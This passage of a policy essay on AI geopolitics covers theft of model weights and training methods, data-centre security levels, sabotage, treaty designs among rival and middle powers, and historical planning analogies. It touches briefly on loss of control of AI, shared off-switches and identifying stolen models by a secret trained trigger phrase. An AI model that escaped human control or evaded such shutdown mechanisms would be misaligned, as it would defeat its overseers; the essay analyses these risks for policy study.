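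North Korea would have too few chips to run millions of copies of a model as automated researchers or to train a successor. Banerjee argues that Russia could not sell access more cheaply than OpenAI, because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale.

For China, the methods behind a model may be worth more than the model itself. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to RAND's 2024 report, finds that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one working model. The method is useless without chips, data and engineers, though a poor state could sell it to a richer one.

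Methods are also harder to protect than weights, because researchers carry them in their heads and may reveal them in conversation. Even perfect security for the weights would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved if the adversary is China, though it would solve most of it if the adversary is North Korea.

### Could there be a market for stolen models?

Banerjee thinks other states might pay more than $100 million for stolen weights, but he also has doubts about this market. Free models are only months behind the frontier, and a buyer without many chips could do little with a stolen frontier model. A seller would also struggle to sell the same weights many times, because the first buyer could resell them at almost no cost.

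Ladish describes NSO Group, an Israeli company that has sold phone-hacking software to several governments. Someone who stole a model's weights could likewise keep them and sell access to the model, which would also let customers without chips use it. But more customers would increase the risk of exposure, because a developer that got access could identify its own model, for example by entering a secret phrase it had trained the model to recognise.

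A market for stolen models is therefore plausible only if the stolen model is well ahead of the free ones and the buyer wants it for something worth tens of millions of dollars, such as espionage. If the gap between the best models and the free ones widened, more buyers would meet those conditions.

A model may have been stolen even if no copy has appeared in public. The Washington Times (2024) reports that a security official at one laboratory had dismissed the danger of Chinese theft because no similar model had appeared in China. The story is third-hand, but the reasoning is clearly poor, because a spy agency that wanted a model for its own work would have every reason to hide it.

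### What does stronger security cost?

Ladish guessed in 2024 that reaching SL5 might take five years of research and a third of an AI company's budget. Some of the people behind RAND's scale later published a proposal with IFP, a Washington think tank, for the government to own a few data centres built to SL5, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Even $50 billion would be less than 8 percent of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026, so money may be a smaller obstacle than time and lost research.

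Under strict security, researchers wait for approval before running experiments, cannot freely move data and may not discuss their work with colleagues on other teams. Safety researchers could suffer most, because much of their work involves testing the newest models in unexpected ways. These burdens grow when methods must be protected as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest security levels to include limits on researchers' travel and communication.

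If strict security slows research by 10 percent for two years, the leader loses about 2.4 months. When a theft would wipe out a six-month lead, security saves more time than it loses only if it cuts the chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. For a two-year lead, a cut of more than 10 points is enough. This calculation covers only the race with China, so it leaves out the benefit of keeping dangerous models from other states.

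No company wants to accept the delay alone. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) stopped promising to meet the strictest standards by itself, arguing that some might be impossible to meet without other companies and governments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* adds another reason for the change. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards.

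IFP suggests developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later when to use them. That would avoid much of the immediate delay, but it works only if officials recognise a dangerous model early enough to move it into a secure site. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting more narrowly, with roughly SL4 protection for the riskiest models that companies use internally.

### Could better security make the race worse?

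If China can steal an American model within weeks, it matters little to either country that the United States won the race. Good security makes the lead last longer, so both countries have more reason to race.

In RAND's two-player model, stronger security can turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma by making second place worth less. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, where *x* is a cautious country's chance of beating one that rushes, *A* and *B* are the values of getting AGI first and second, and *c* is the harm from the shared dangers. Suppose that *x* is 20 percent, *A* is 100 and *c* is 20. If theft is easy, *B* might be 60, which makes the left side 12, so mutual caution can hold. If security cuts *B* to 10, the left side rises to 27 and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. These figures are invented, but the direction of the effect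 follows from the model.

Poor security is also dangerous because a leader that expects its model to be stolen cannot pause for safety without risking its lead. Ladish argues that a government willing to steal a model is unlikely to handle it carefully.

Security's effect on the race depends on whom it stops. SL4 would keep many weaker states out but leave China able to steal the model with a top-priority operation, so it would reduce the spread of dangerous models without raising the stakes much between Washington and Beijing. SL5 would raise those stakes, and could leave Russia with sabotage as its only way to limit an American lead. These risks are a reason to pair SL5 with some assurance to rivals, but they are not a reason to leave the weights exposed.

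### A few sites at home or many abroad?

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, while a saboteur has to damage most of the sites that run the model. Spreading a model over more data centres therefore makes theft easier and sabotage harder. If each site has a 1 percent chance of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft is 3 percent with three sites and 26 percent with thirty. But losing one site removes a third of the capacity when there are three, and about 3 percent when there are thirty.

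| Adversary | A few large sites at home | Many sites abroad |
|---|---|---|
| China | Fewer copies to guard, but each site is a valuable target for sabotage | More copies, staff and suppliers for spies to target, but harder to disable all at once |
| Iran | Beyond the range of its missiles | Gulf sites are within range, though each strike does less damage |
| Russia or North Korea | An attack would risk nuclear war | Sites in Europe or East Asia are easier to reach, but an attack would still risk a wider war |
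| The host government, after a quarrel | No foreign host to worry about | It could seize a site, cut off its power or help its own spies get in |

A planner who worries mainly about Chinese theft will prefer a few heavily guarded sites at home, which would also make SL5 more affordable. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres strengthen the case for building at home, but they also show why sites abroad should be spread out, as the Emirates now plan. A large country can partly combine the two approaches by dividing its capacity among several domestic sites that are far apart.

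The host government matters even if it is friendly. RAND's levels assume a foreign thief working in secret, and its experts warn that companies will find it much harder to protect weights from intelligence services operating in their own country. Such services may be able to inspect equipment, pressure employees or enter the building. A data centre that met SL4 in Texas might not meet it in Abu Dhabi, even with the same guards and hardware.

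The choice need not be the same for every model. A company could train its models and keep unreleased ones at a few sites at home, and run older models at many sites abroad, where a theft would give away less. It would also need spare capacity elsewhere in case one of those sites failed. Host governments would have less leverage because they would never hold the newest weights. For the same reason, they might doubt any American promise to give them equal access.

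## Should agreements be made with one rival or with many states?

An international agreement could promise host governments equal access to AI, or it could limit what the signatories build. Either way, the leader has to decide whom to negotiate with. Three designs dominate the debate: a deal between the United States and China, a coalition of American partners that excludes its rivals, and a pact that middle powers start without either great power.

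| | US-China agreement | American-led coalition | Pact begun by middle powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The two leaders, then as many others as they can bring in | Democracies, then states that accept their terms | Non-dominant countries, then the great powers |
| What members verify | Chips, large training runs and AI research | Members' safety tests and where chips go | The same things as in a US-China agreement |
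| Who enforces | Washington and Beijing | Mostly the United States, by refusing chips | All members together, starting with trade penalties |
| What outsiders can do | Host chips, catch up or resist a joint monopoly | Race, build their own supply chain or sabotage | Put pressure on members one at a time |

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) reports that China and the United States then promised to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold talks on AI in November. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

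Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that an order Trump signed defines "super intelligence" as everything that people already call AI. She objects that the term can then no longer mark the point at which more capable systems need closer checks. That would be a problem for any treaty meant to keep AI development short of superintelligence, because the negotiators would first have to agree on what they were banning.

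The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would be hard to check, since no foreign inspector could tell whether an officer had considered a target before approving it.

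The incident channel could be more useful, even when a third country causes the incident. If Russia sabotaged an American training run and Washington suspected China, Beijing would at least have a quick way to deny responsibility.

### A US-China agreement to stop short of superintelligence

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They would let the United States and China lead but want every country to join eventually.

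Members of the proposed agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and would not restrict smaller ones. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s together outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using power consumption, purchase records and whistleblowers, and inspectors would check how owners used the chips.

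An agreement between only the United States and China would not be enough. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up.

An outsider could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations with little hardware. An H100 running at half its top speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the limit in two years, and a thousand would reach it in less than two weeks. Under the abandoned Diffusion Rule, a single Polish university could have bought more than a thousand H100s every year without a licence.

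A run of that size would not produce superintelligence today, but better methods reduce the number of operations needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this number falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would be monitoring runs that small. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better methods as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do this research, which makes it easier to monitor, but a country outside the agreement could offer those people jobs.

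The two governments would also need outside help to count new AI chips. MIRI's *Summary* notes that TSMC makes most AI chips on machines that only ASML builds. This concentration makes counting possible, but it has to happen in Taiwan, which Beijing does not accept as a state that can sign treaties. A US-China agreement would therefore need at least one awkward side deal before it could work.

Other countries might also see a two-country agreement as a joint monopoly. Scher and colleagues would start with a governing council of only two members because a small council can change the rules quickly. States with particular power or leverage would join later. To India or France, this would look like two governments deciding what everyone else may build. Since the two countries already own most of the chips and nearly all the frontier models, a freeze would preserve their lead.

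Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence, backed by sanctions and, as a last resort, active disruption, to bring other countries into an agreement or stop those that refuse. That seems plausible for most countries, but less so for Russia, which is already under heavy sanctions and has nuclear weapons.

Two rivals that hate each other might still sign an agreement against a common threat. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it, and Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. But in both cases the invasion had already begun, whereas superintelligence does not exist yet and some members of the coalition would still hope to profit from it. MIRI accepts that the threat is less clear, and expects it to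 become clearer in time.

### The entente and Tegmark's objection

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, shares many of these fears but wants democracies to face them from a position of strength. In a 2024 essay he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would develop AI quickly, secure its chip supply and hold its adversaries back. It would pressure other governments with its military superiority and offer them a share of AI's benefits, until even hostile ones found it better to stop competing.

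Amodei set out a fuller version of the coalition proposal in June 2026 in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety tests, help one another approve AI-designed drugs, build drones and cyber defences together, and promise not to use AI for repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would admit less democratic states that met its standards, and Amodei hopes the whole world would eventually join. Anthropic argues that if the United States and its allies stopped chip smuggling and distillation, they could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that this lead would also help safety talks with China.

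Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, attacked the 2024 version as a "suicide race", in which, unlike an arms race, both sides lose if either one finishes. He argues that developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, and that if democracies race to build it first, China will too, and both will neglect safety.

Amodei's newer plan partly addresses this. He now wants independent testers to examine powerful models and governments to be able to block dangerous ones. But these checks would apply only inside the coalition, and the plan still depends on staying well ahead of China. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A Chinese official who believed that would have every reason to speed up, whatever the coalition promised about testing. Tegmark is therefore right that this is still a race, though the leader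 might be more careful.

Whether the race is suicidal depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. A permanent dictatorship requires a dictator who still controls the AI, so the more likely loss of control is, the less it matters who wins. According to Scher and colleagues, Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. At those odds he can still think a Chinese victory is the bigger danger, but Tegmark can't, because he thinks loss of control is the default outcome.

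Tegmark proposes that each country allow only "tool AI", meaning systems that people can reliably control, and require developers to prove that new systems qualify. He expects the United States and China to adopt such standards separately, out of self-interest, as they did for drugs and aircraft. They could then jointly "strong-arm" weaker countries into following. His alternative to the entente would thus lead to much the same result as MIRI's draft, with two great powers imposing rules on everyone else.

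Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects to the entente because of the countries it leaves out. An engineered disease would not stop at the coalition's borders, and members could not inspect the countries they trust least. He prefers the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors, which included rivals from the start. Including a rival gives inspectors a right to look, but the rival can still leave the treaty or hide what it is doing. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then left to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons while secretly expanding its own programme.

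### Can middle powers start without the great powers?

In September 2026 the leaders of Canada, Finland, France and Norway were exchanging messages about global AI controls, according to *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026). Norway and Finland suggested a global supervisory regime, and Canada's Mark Carney proposed a "technology stability" body to set norms. Bello wants to start smaller, with Canada and the European Union demanding information about the most capable models, which companies often do not release.

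Amadori and co-authors, from the safety groups Conjecture and ControlAI, want middle powers to go much further and deter anyone, including the United States, from building superintelligence. They think most middle powers are drifting into a "Vassal's Wager", in which a country sides with a superpower and hopes to keep its independence after that superpower wins. Davidson's bargain is a tougher version of the same bet.

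Members would first accept inspections of their own AI work, along the lines of MIRI's draft. They would refuse to sell AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outside country did more dangerous research, members would tighten export controls, then impose targeted sanctions and later a broad embargo, and finally cut that country off from their economies altogether. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

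The members would publish each red line and its penalty in advance so that nobody could be surprised, and they would act together so that no single member would bear all the retaliation. As the group grew, states would lose more by staying outside. Amadori et al. hope that one superpower would eventually join to hurt the other, which would then be isolated.

The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of the world's economic output and 20 percent of its people. Rich countries could meet the first condition more easily than the second. The six G7 countries other than the United States produce a little under a fifth of world output but have about 5 percent of the population. The European Union and India together would narrowly meet both conditions. But India is one of the countries that prefer to deal with everyone, and if it left, the group would fall below both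 thresholds.

The plan is most vulnerable to members leaving. In an online discussion of it, a critic pointed out that Washington could press members one at a time, while China used its own methods, and make early defection attractive. One of the plan's authors conceded the point and suggested heavy penalties for leaving. Those might keep a small country in the group, but the group could hardly threaten India with anything worse than the United States could. The European Union has a similar weakness because its sanctions need the consent of every member government, so Washington could block them by winning over just one.

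The same critic also said that American or Chinese leaders might accept enormous economic losses to get superintelligence if they thought it was two to five years away. The author replied that this was why the plan included self-defence, and that economic measures could at least slow the superpowers down. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, credits the plan with being honest about what success would take, including threats to sabotage a former ally's digital infrastructure. But he sees no way that Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy.

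A proposal called the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would give more states the power to stop AI projects. It builds on MAIM, the idea that states will sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. An international organisation would gather most frontier compute in a few secure sites and develop AI there. The organisation would at first make decisions quickly, like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put its members' heavy industry under a joint authority in the 1950s. Every member state could monitor the sites and halt dangerous work, through shared off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone. France, Britain or the EU could start the process by forming an open coalition and announcing what would make them intervene.

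Spreading this power protects members against a takeover by the organisation or its host. It also multiplies false alarms. Suppose that 20 states each have a 2 percent chance a year of halting the work by mistake. If any one of them can do it, the yearly chance of at least one mistaken halt is:

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 0.33$$

If a halt requires three states and their mistakes are independent, the chance of a mistaken halt falls below 1 percent. But a government that wanted to misuse the system would need to keep only 18 of the 20 states from acting, and it could do so one at a time. These figures are invented, but the trade-off exists however many states a halt requires.

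### Sharing benefits as a security policy

The leader can also use foreign aid for security purposes, giving other countries a stake in its success so that they are less inclined to resist. It could offer access to frontier models on equal terms, chips, medicines, a share of AI companies' profits, or help against cyberattacks.

As with Davidson's bargain, the problem is that the leader must keep its promise after it no longer needs anyone's help. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy". Under anarchy, a weaker state can punish a broken promise by siding with another state. In James Fearon's standard account of this problem, published in 1995, two governments may fight even though both can see a better bargain, because the one gaining strength cannot credibly promise not to use that strength later.

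A simple example shows how much trust this takes. Suppose that a supplier country could withhold its goods now and, after its losses, force a settlement worth 25 units a year for ten years, or 250 in total. The leader offers it 30 a year instead. After the first year, however, the leader will have other suppliers and could get away with paying 5. If π is the chance that it keeps its word, the country should accept only if:

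$$30 + 9\,[30\pi + 5(1-\pi)] \ge 250, \quad \text{so} \quad \pi \ge 0.78$$

A kept promise would be worth 300 to the country, more than it could get by force, but it should still refuse the deal unless it is at least 78 percent sure that the leader will keep its word. If the leader hands over part of the payment at the start, in assets it cannot take back, so that the country is guaranteed 15 a year instead of 5, the country needs to be only 63 percent sure.

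*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself so that backing out is impossible or leaves one worse off, and calls it credible if others believe it. Access to a model over the internet is a poor commitment by this test because it can be withdrawn quickly. Amodei's essay asked democracies to share AI's benefits, and a Commerce Department order then barred the citizens of every US ally from his company's newest models. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) dates the essay to 11 June and the order to the following day.

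The leader takes the least risk by giving benefits it can take back, but its partners should trust those benefits least. Sharing model weights would be convincing, but the weights would be easy to steal or misuse. Factories, power stations and medicines come closer to satisfying both sides. Shares in AI companies would be harder to cancel than a promise of future payments, but governments could still freeze them, as Western governments did with about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022.

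Joint ownership would bind the leader more tightly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would develop advanced AI and distribute it internationally. If several governments owned the models and staffed the data centres, an American official could not cut the others off simply by sending a letter. Partners could also keep some means of retaliation. Davidson's essay for Forethought mentions placing American data centres where others could easily attack them, such as in space. But making the data centres easier to attack, which would reassure a partner such as Japan, would also make them a more tempting target for Russia.

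Partners can protect themselves more simply by giving up their leverage in stages. The Netherlands could license chipmaking machines one year at a time, as long as the United States kept providing access, so neither side would have to trust the other with much at once. This works only while the leader still needs the machines.

### Which agreement fits which adversary?

A planner who assumes a single rival could choose either a US-China agreement or the entente, depending on what they think drives China. If Beijing would race mainly because it fears an American victory, a US-China agreement would remove that cause. If it would seek dominance anyway and cheat on any treaty, the entente makes more sense. As long as the evidence of a Chinese crash programme stays thin, the first possibility is worth testing seriously, and the November talks are an easy way to begin.

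The middle-power pact uses a different adversary model, in which the United States is one of the dangers. An American planner would not choose it, but should expect it to gain support whenever Washington breaks a promise to its allies.

A planner using the broad model needs signatories beyond the United States and China, though they need not all sign the same document. Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have to take part from the first day because nobody can count chips without them, and benefit sharing is the natural way to compensate them. Russia matters less as a developer than as a possible saboteur, so it mainly needs evidence that the United States and China have stopped. North Korea would probably either sign nothing or cheat, so the remaining options are security and export controls. Most other countries could join later. If Scher and colleagues are right about how far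 behind the next developer is, Washington and Beijing would have a couple of years to persuade them.

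## What have earlier powers lost by planning against the wrong adversary?

Leading powers had to choose their adversaries long before AI. Britain began with a broad naval standard and later narrowed it to Germany. In the 1980s the United States treated Japan, an ally, as its chief rival in computer chips, and it has replaced its main planning standard three times since the Cold War. Planners in these cases usually knew which countries might cause trouble but were much worse at predicting what kind.

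### Britain's two-power standard

The Naval Defence Act of May 1889 committed Britain to the two-power standard, under which the Royal Navy had to have at least as many battleships as the next two largest navies combined, then those of France and Russia. Parliament paid a little over £20 million, spread over several years, for 70 new ships, including ten battleships. The whole navy had been costing about £13 million a year.

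The standard didn't specify an enemy, so ministers could set the size of the fleet by counting foreign battleships, without deciding who was likely to attack. It covered an alliance between any two naval powers. But it required Britain to build more ships whenever one of those powers did, even a friendly one.

Historians disagree about whether Britain needed so large a fleet in 1889. Arthur Marder, whose account was long the standard one, pointed to war scares with Russia in 1885 and France in 1888, and to the prospect of the two becoming allies. Blockaded ships had also escaped easily in naval exercises in 1888. Mullins and Beeler (2016), in *The Royal Navy and the 1889 Naval Defence Act*, reject Marder's account based on British naval attachés' reports. They find that the Admiralty was well informed and not alarmed by either country's navy, or by the two together. Most Liberals in Parliament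 opposed the Act, according to *Facing the Vortex of Militarism*, a paper on the party's naval policy.

The Act may have created some of the danger it was supposed to meet. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, France and Russia responded with building programmes that threatened to leave Britain below its own standard. The Admiralty then wanted up to seven more battleships of a new design. William Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, thought Britain was already strong enough and resigned in 1894 after refusing to support the navy's budget. France and Russia completed their alliance that year. Marder was therefore right that they might combine, although they were mainly worried about Germany. By 1904, the British navy was costing almost £37 million a year.

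Germany had meanwhile begun building a fleet to challenge Britain's, under laws passed in 1898 and 1900. Britain could not treat every naval power as a possible enemy, so it settled its disputes with most of them. It accepted American control of a future Central American canal in 1901, allied with Japan in 1902, and reached colonial agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. Japan also helped by destroying much of the Russian fleet in 1905. The Admiralty brought more of its ships back to home waters.

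In 1912, Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, announced a new standard: 60 percent more dreadnoughts, the most modern type of battleship, than Germany had. If the second-largest navy has *N*₂ battleships and the third-largest has *N*₃, the two standards require:

$$\text{two-power: } N_2 + N_3 \qquad \text{Germany only: } 1.6\,N_2$$

The new standard required a smaller fleet than the old one only if the third-largest navy was more than 60 percent as large as the second. It also freed Britain from matching the growing American navy, which British ministers did not expect to fight.

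Few historians think Britain was wrong to focus on Germany by 1912, but that choice left gaps in its defences. Britain moved battleships from the Mediterranean to the North Sea and relied on France to replace them there, which made it harder for Britain to stay out of a war between France and Germany in 1914. In Asia it relied on Japan, which became an enemy after the alliance ended and captured Singapore in 1942. The Admiralty also prepared mainly for a battle between surface fleets, but German submarines came closer to defeating Britain. They sank more than 800,000 tons of Allied and neutral shipping in April 1917 alone.

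Britain's switch worked as well as it did because diplomacy came first. Britain made colonial concessions to give France and Russia reasons not to fight before it stopped planning against them. An American planner who wants to concentrate on China would need to do something similar with the countries that could interrupt chip supplies or attack data centres.

### American defence planning since the Cold War

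| Period | What planners prepared for | What this left uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Cold War | A global war with the Soviet Union | Guerrilla war in Vietnam |
| From 1993 | Two regional wars at nearly the same time | Long occupations; enemies that could keep American forces away from nearby bases |
| From 2001 | Ways of fighting, whoever the enemy might be | The drones, special forces and helicopters needed in Iraq and Afghanistan |
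| From 2018 | War with China or Russia, and later mainly China | The ammunition needed for a long land war |

After the Soviet Union collapsed, American planners had no single opponent large enough to justify their forces. In *Report on the Bottom-Up Review* (1993), Defense Secretary Les Aspin proposed basing them instead on the need to win two major regional wars at nearly the same time. His planners tested the proposed forces against two hypothetical invasions, one of Kuwait and Saudi Arabia by Iraq and one of South Korea by North Korea. Each war would need four or five Army divisions, four or five aircraft carriers with their escorts, ten wings of Air Force fighters and 100 heavy bombers.

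Aspin gave two reasons for planning for a second war. An aggressor in one region might attack if American forces were busy in another, and the extra forces would help if a future enemy turned out to be stronger than expected or found allies. He therefore used two named enemies as a hedge against unknown ones.

Like Cold War planners, Aspin's staff assumed that forces built for the largest wars could handle most smaller jobs. *Shaping America's Future Military* (Gunzinger, 2013), a study by a former Pentagon planner, notes that they treated peacekeeping as a "lesser included" case. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that liberals saw the two-war goal as a Cold War relic unsuited to crises such as those in Rwanda and Haiti, while conservatives said the budget could not pay for it. Aspin's successor, William Perry, admitted that it would be several years before the armed forces could fight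 two such wars at once. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Legacy of the Bottom-Up Review* (2003) blames Aspin for announcing a large budget cut before anyone had worked out how it would affect the forces. Troxell, an Army colonel, defended the two-war goal as a logical way to plan in an uncertain world and thought it could be adjusted.

The Pentagon's choice of enemies affected what it bought. In 1997, planners limited the Air Force to 21 B-2 stealth bombers, reasoning that stopping invasions in Korea and the Gulf would not require more. They expected shorter-range fighters to reach nearby bases within days and take over. That plan was reasonable against Iraq, but much less so against China, which has built missiles to hit such bases. By 2006, planners wanted new long-range stealth aircraft because the force had too many short-range ones.

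The capabilities-based review of 2001 was meant to prevent such narrow planning. The Department of Defense finished most of it before the attacks of 11 September, and did not expect any rival to match the United States soon. Planners decided that the armed forces should be able to fight two overlapping wars but overthrow only one hostile government at a time. By the spring of 2003, the United States had overthrown the governments of Afghanistan and Iraq and had troops in both countries.

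The invasion of Iraq was close to what Aspin's planners had prepared for, and American troops took Baghdad in about three weeks, but the occupation was harder. Gunzinger finds that the 2001 review called for stronger special forces but did not foresee how many special forces, drones, surveillance systems and helicopters the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan would require. Nearly 7,000 American service members died in those wars. Better planning would have saved only some of them, since the decision to invade Iraq was political.

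These wars also delayed preparations against China. The 2006 review called for new capabilities in the Pacific but provided no extra money for them, so the Pentagon postponed many of the review's proposals. In 2018, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made competition between states the main concern, ahead of terrorism. According to the Congressional Research Service, he argued that the American military advantage over China and Russia had been shrinking. In 2022, the Biden administration made China the main standard for planning.

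Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. American factories were making about 14,000 standard artillery shells a month, which Ukrainian gunners could fire in a few days. Mattis had named Russia as a main competitor, so the United States had again identified the adversary but misjudged the kind of war. In late February 2026, the United States went to war with Iran, which the Department of War had ranked fourth among threats a month earlier. Washington chose when to start that war, so it is weak evidence of bad forecasting, but it shows that a government's own decisions can overturn its ranking of adversaries.

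Gunzinger doubts that any of these standards changed the armed forces very much. The plans of 1993, 1997 and 2001 all called for ten active Army divisions, though for different stated reasons. He argues that budget cuts and actual wars had more effect, because each review added missions and let the services justify what they were already buying. If he is right, naming the wrong adversary may do less damage than naming the right one and then changing nothing. The choice of adversary can have faster effects in AI policy, because a new export rule can stop a shipment the day it takes effect.

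### Japan's chipmakers

In the 1980s, the United States faced a technological rival, Japan, that was also an ally. Their dispute centred on DRAMs, the memory chips that computers use for temporary storage. Irwin (1996) reports in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* that the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japan's share rose from under 30 percent to 75 percent.

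American officials disagreed about what kind of problem this was. The Commerce Department and the trade representative's office sympathised with the chipmakers. The State Department and the National Security Council did not want to call Japan an unfair trader, because it hosted American bases and helped contain the Soviet Union. When officials proposed import targets for Japan in January 1985, the secretaries of state and defence reminded President Ronald Reagan of America's "larger interests in Japan", and the idea went no further.

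The chip industry won the argument the next year. Under an agreement reached in July 1986, Japan promised to stop its companies from selling chips in the United States below their "fair value", and the Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company. In a secret letter, Japan also recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years.

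Washington soon accused Japan of breaking the agreement by selling chips too cheaply in other countries. The CIA lured salesmen from one Japanese company into making such a sale in Hong Kong, so American negotiators could show the invoices to Japanese officials. In April 1987, Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools.

The agreement raised prices because the Japanese government made its companies produce less. A common memory chip that cost about $2.20 at the end of 1986 cost $3.50 two years later. Much of the extra money went to Japan, whose companies earned an estimated $1.2 billion from one type of DRAM in 1988. Irwin cites a rough calculation that the agreement cost American chip buyers $1.2 billion and gave foreign producers $835 million and American producers only $260 million.

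American companies that had left the DRAM business did not return. Six American chip and computer companies, with support from IBM, planned a joint memory company, but the plan collapsed in January 1990 because too few others would invest or promise to buy its chips. Irwin reports that the higher prices sped up the entry of South Korea's Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Their chip businesses later became the two South Korean firms that now make most high-bandwidth memory for AI. A policy meant to counter the lead of one ally, Japan, therefore helped South Korea, also an ally, gain leverage over the United States.

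Most economists who have studied the price floor think it was a mistake. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concludes that it hurt American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because it did not apply inside Japan, where computer makers could still buy cheap chips. The Clinton administration believed that the agreement as a whole had helped save American chipmakers. Johnson (1996), in *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, disagrees, saying the agreement nearly destroyed the computer industry. That is an exaggeration, because computer sales were growing quickly at the time. Irwin is more careful, though he worked in 1986 and 1987 for the Council of Economic Advisers, whose economists were sceptical of the agreement.

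Other parts of the policy are easier to defend. Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2 percent at the end of 1992, which Irwin partly credits to pressure from the Japanese government. The Pentagon, worried that American weapons would depend on foreign chips, paid $100 million a year for five years towards Sematech, a research group run by American chipmakers. American firms regained the lead in world chip sales in 1993, but mainly because they were strong in microprocessors, so neither measure clearly caused the recovery.

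Japan did harm American security in the 1980s, when the toolmaker Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. Tariffs on computers and minimum prices for memory chips could not have prevented that sale. Washington had recognized that an ally could be dangerous, but it spent most of its effort on Japan's market share.

### Was the threat deterred or imaginary?

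France and Russia never attacked Britain, and North Korea has not invaded South Korea again. Planners may have exaggerated the danger, or their preparations may have worked. Aspin believed preparation mattered, writing that "we most often deter the conflicts that we plan for" and end up fighting ones we did not plan for.

A small calculation shows how little can be learned from peace. Suppose that a historian gives a 50 percent chance that a threat was real. If it was real, the enemy would have attacked a well-prepared country with a probability of 5 percent and an unprepared one with a probability of 60 percent. If it was imaginary, nobody would have attacked either. After years without an attack, the chance that the threat was real is:

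$$\text{prepared: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5} \approx 49\% \qquad \text{unprepared: } \frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5} \approx 29\%$$

These figures are invented, but they show that peace is good evidence of a false alarm only when the country had done little to defend itself. A well-prepared country learns almost nothing from peace about whether the threat was real. Broad preparations tend to look wasteful afterwards because most of the enemies they covered never attack. After a surprise attack, narrow preparations look negligent even if the choice was reasonable at the time.

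Historians can partly avoid this problem by studying what governments knew and wanted instead of what happened. Mullins and Beeler do this for Britain, and their evidence that the Admiralty was calm in 1889 is more useful than the fact that France never attacked. But the Admiralty could have been wrong about France and Russia, so French and Russian records are better evidence of what those governments intended. A crisis sometimes provides a test too, as in 1898, when Britain and France nearly went to war over Fashoda, a fort on the upper Nile. The French gave way partly because they knew their navy would lose, which suggests the British fleet deterred at least one war, though a smaller fleet might have been enough.

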